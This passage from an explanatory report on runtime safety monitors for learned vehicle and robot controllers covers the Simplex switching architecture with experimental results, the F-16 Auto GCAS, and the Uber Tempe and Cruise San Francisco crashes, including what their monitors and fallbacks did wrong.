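The monitor's calculation was fast enough for the car's small onboard computer. With a limit of 25 milliseconds per check, it took about 10 milliseconds on average and overran the limit in fewer than one check in 1,000. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, it overran in up to 1.7% of checks. The learned controllers ran on a separate computer, though, because the camera network needed too much of the onboard computer's capacity.

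### Collisions with and without the monitor

The first study did not test the controllers with the monitor off, so it provides no coverage figure. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, made that comparison in simulation, with other cars moving on the track at 0.5 metres per second. They tested the camera network and two hand-written controllers, one that follows a fixed path and one that steers towards the widest gap. Each controller drove 60 one-minute runs without the monitor and 60 with it.

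| Controller | Runs with a collision, monitor off | Runs with a collision, monitor on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 | 12 |
| Path follower | 34 | 0 |
| Gap follower | 6 | 10 |

The monitor cut the camera network's collisions by about 70% and eliminated the path follower's, but the gap follower did worse with it. All ten of the gap follower's monitored collisions came in the slowest tests, at 0.5 metres per second with two opponents, where it had none without the monitor. The fallback in this study was the same gap-following program capped at 0.3 metres per second, so switching to it only slowed the car, and other cars may have hit it from behind. This explanation is uncertain, because the monitored gap follower had no collisions at 0.5 metres per second with three opponents.

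Because of the speed cap, interventions also slow the vehicle. If the learned controller drives at 1 metre per second 40% of the time and the fallback drives at 0.3 metres per second the rest of the time, the average speed is at most 0.58 metres per second. When Musau and colleagues made the monitor forecast much further ahead, they eliminated the remaining collisions, but the fallback drove much more of the time.

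Allowing for errors in the model of the car similarly reduced the share of time the camera network kept control. With exact parameters it kept control 80% of the time, but this fell to 45% when the monitor allowed for errors of 30% in the parameters. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, the share fell from 77% to 42% at the same error level, and to less than 2% when the monitor allowed for errors of 45%. As in the earlier pavement example, wide enough margins leave the learned controller almost nothing to do.

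The failures in these trials came from the alarm logic, which looked only a second ahead, and possibly from the fallback. The monitor received the positions of the walls, cones and other cars, so the trials did not test whether it could detect them.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two physical versions of the Simplex architecture. The first controls a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright by swinging a horizontal arm. A small neural network, trained in simulation, normally does the balancing. The monitor calculates an instability index

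V = xᵀPx

where x contains the two angles and their rates of change, and P is a fixed matrix. The fallback can restore balance from any state with V below 1. The monitor switches to the fallback when V reaches 1 and switches back only when V has fallen below 0.1. In a test where somebody pushed the pole, the network made the disturbance worse, the fallback restored balance, and the network then resumed control.

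To guarantee safety, the monitor would have to predict V one step ahead, because a single bad command could put the pole beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time. They argue that the calculated region is much smaller than the true recoverable one, and no single command put the pole beyond recovery in their experiments.

The pendulum's control program runs every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips through the neural network took 3.976 milliseconds, leaving little time to spare. The monitor checks that the network's output is fresh, so a late command can also trigger a switch to the fallback.

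The second machine is a rover that drives along a 20-metre corridor course with two bends. A neural network sets its speed and turning rate from three lidar distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees on each side. The monitor uses the same distances to define three zones around the rover. It caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the innermost zone, it stops the rover until a person allows it to continue.

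The rover's reward fails the earlier test comparing crashing with parking, because a crash can score higher. At each step, the network received the distance covered minus 1. A collision subtracted 100, and reaching the end added 300. A rover that stood still for the full 1,000 steps scored −1,000, while one that drove at 1 metre per second and crashed after 10 metres scored about −190. Nesti and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the reward, but the rover still behaved well in normal conditions. This is another case where a lenient penalty did not by itself produce a reckless controller.

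They therefore had to create danger to test the monitor:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at almost its top speed of 3 metres per second, and the zones slowed it to a stop before it hit the wall.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between lidar scans.
- They simulated a cyber-attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, the zones limited its speed near the walls, and it completed the course.

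These demonstrations show that the switching works on real hardware, but Nesti and colleagues do not report collision rates. The tests also did not address the risk of a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. The network and the monitor use the same three distances from one lidar, so a wrong reading could cause both to fail. The side zones were small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide.

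### A monitor in service on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has operated on US Air Force F-16 fighters since 2014. The controller it overrides is a human pilot, but Hobbs and colleagues treat it as an example of the same architecture. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the fallback always performs the same manoeuvre. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

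In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while he did not respond to cockpit warnings or his instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A monitor that only warned would have failed, since nobody in the aircraft could act on its warnings.

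False alarms are a particular problem for a fighter, because its pilot may have good reason to fly fast and low. Shapiro gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not push the aircraft or the pilot beyond their limits or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation.
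3. Prevent collisions.

The designers therefore ranked avoiding unnecessary interventions above preventing crashes, the monitor's main purpose. To achieve both, they made the monitor intervene late. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), it starts the recovery at the last instant that can still prevent the crash. This is the stopping-distance rule with very little margin, and it works only if the position, the terrain map and the predicted manoeuvre are all accurate. Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure.

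The official number of saves depends on the date and the source. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's later page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 and 13. In 2016 the Air Force predicted that the system would save 10 lives over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The system passed that figure within about six years of entering service.

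AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). If both figures are right, the system could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths.

A car's monitor has a harder task than an aircraft's ground-collision monitor, because pedestrians are not on a map and may change direction, whereas terrain is mapped and does not move. A hard climb is also nearly always a safe response to approaching terrain, but the right response for a car depends on what is behind or beside it, or under it, as in one case described below.

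### The Tempe collision: six seconds of data

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The car was travelling at about 72 km/h when it detected her and 63 km/h when it hit her.

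| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
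| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The sensors worked, but the software misinterpreted their data. Radar detected her when the car was still more than 100 metres away. At that speed, the car needed about 39 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay followed by braking at 7 metres per second squared.

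The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and an assumed goal. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her past positions, which were the evidence that she was walking across the road. It then treated her as stationary or assumed that she was travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB says that the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

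A simple monitor could also have been late. The pedestrian was first partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 27 metres away, based on the recorded speeds. A stopping-distance rule that ignored everybody outside the path would have raised its alarm only then, when the car needed 12 metres more to stop. A timely alarm would have required a wide sideways clearance or a prediction that she would keep walking.

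### Why the Uber car did not brake

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

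After that second, the system was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much each restriction mattered. When the emergency condition was met, the car was about 21 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at about 70 km/h. Without either restriction, full braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to roughly 30 km/h. If only the one-second delay had been removed, the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept the impact speed above 50 km/h.

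The police found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. At that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop, so perfect braking at that point would only just have avoided the collision. There had been a better chance to avoid it in the preceding four seconds.

### The protections that were missing

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo had designed them for a human driver and that they were not compatible with the self-driving system at the time.

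Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. It reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in three variations and avoided the collision in the other 17, because the slower car gave her time to walk out of its path. Braking too late to stop a car can still prevent a collision this way, which Uber's all-or-nothing rule did not take into account.

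These results are probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h), slightly below the car's speed when braking would have started. Still, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it removed a layer of protection.

That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut operators per car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

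The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. In this report's terms, the faults were in detection, which misclassified and wrongly predicted, in the alarm logic, which delayed braking, and in the fallback, which relied on a distracted person. The NTSB did not blame an objective that rewarded speed. Uber's engineers had chosen the braking delay because of false alarms, so it was not something a controller learned.

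After the collision, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent an impact. It also kept Volvo's protections on and put a second operator back in the car. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was the company's own assessment of a case it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other kinds of crossing.

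### San Francisco: a fallback that added harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that a person was trapped underneath. Its fallback for a minor side impact was to pull over to avoid blocking traffic, so it moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars so that they would remain stationary after a similar collision.

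The harm from the dragging came from a detection error followed by the wrong fallback, not from an objective that favoured speed. The car was moving to what its designers considered a safe final state. Several designs described earlier also end a trip by steering to the side of the road. This is sound after many faults, but only if the car can move without hurting anybody.

Analysts using STPA could catch this by asking when a command to pull over would be unsafe. One such case is when a person is under the car or touching it. The resulting constraint might require the car to stay where it is after any contact with a person, or any collision it cannot identify, until somebody has checked. This would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless bump, and on a fast road the stationary car could be a hazard. But on a city street, a needless delay is usually much less serious than driving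 over a person.

The case also shows that a vehicle can still need protection after it leaves the set of recoverable states. Most of the proofs and tests described so far end at the first collision, but in this case what the car did after the collision mattered a great deal for the pedestrian.

### Successes that leave no record

Investigators' reports can show which step between detection and braking failed, but they cannot establish a monitor's coverage, the share of potential accidents it prevents. Calculating coverage requires counting both the accidents prevented and those missed, and accident files contain only the missed ones. If a monitor misses one accident, the file is the same whether it had previously prevented 99 or none.

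Before the Tempe collision, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the company's cars in autonomous mode, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Either needless braking or an inattentive driver can cause such a crash, and the count doesn't separate the two. It also doesn't show how often the software braked correctly for somebody crossing the road.

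The published figures for the F-16 count the crashes that Auto GCAS prevented, but not those it failed to prevent. Even if it had saved 11 aircraft and never failed to prevent a crash it was designed for, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that it prevents at least 76% of such crashes. The claim of 98% therefore needs other evidence, such as the test flights or an analysis of past crashes.

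Incomplete records also affected the decision to introduce the system. According to Shapiro, the Air Force halted the programme in the 1990s on the basis of accident data. In 2003, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the case and found that the study he had been given counted accidents but not flying hours. After adding the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too late or being incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure. An automatic recovery could prevent such deaths.

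A save is also easier to recognise in an aircraft than in a car. An aircraft diving towards the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed without the monitor. When a car brakes for a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the braking may have prevented a death or been unnecessary. Replaying the scene in a simulator with the monitor off could suggest which, but the result would depend on how well the simulator predicts what the pedestrian would have done.
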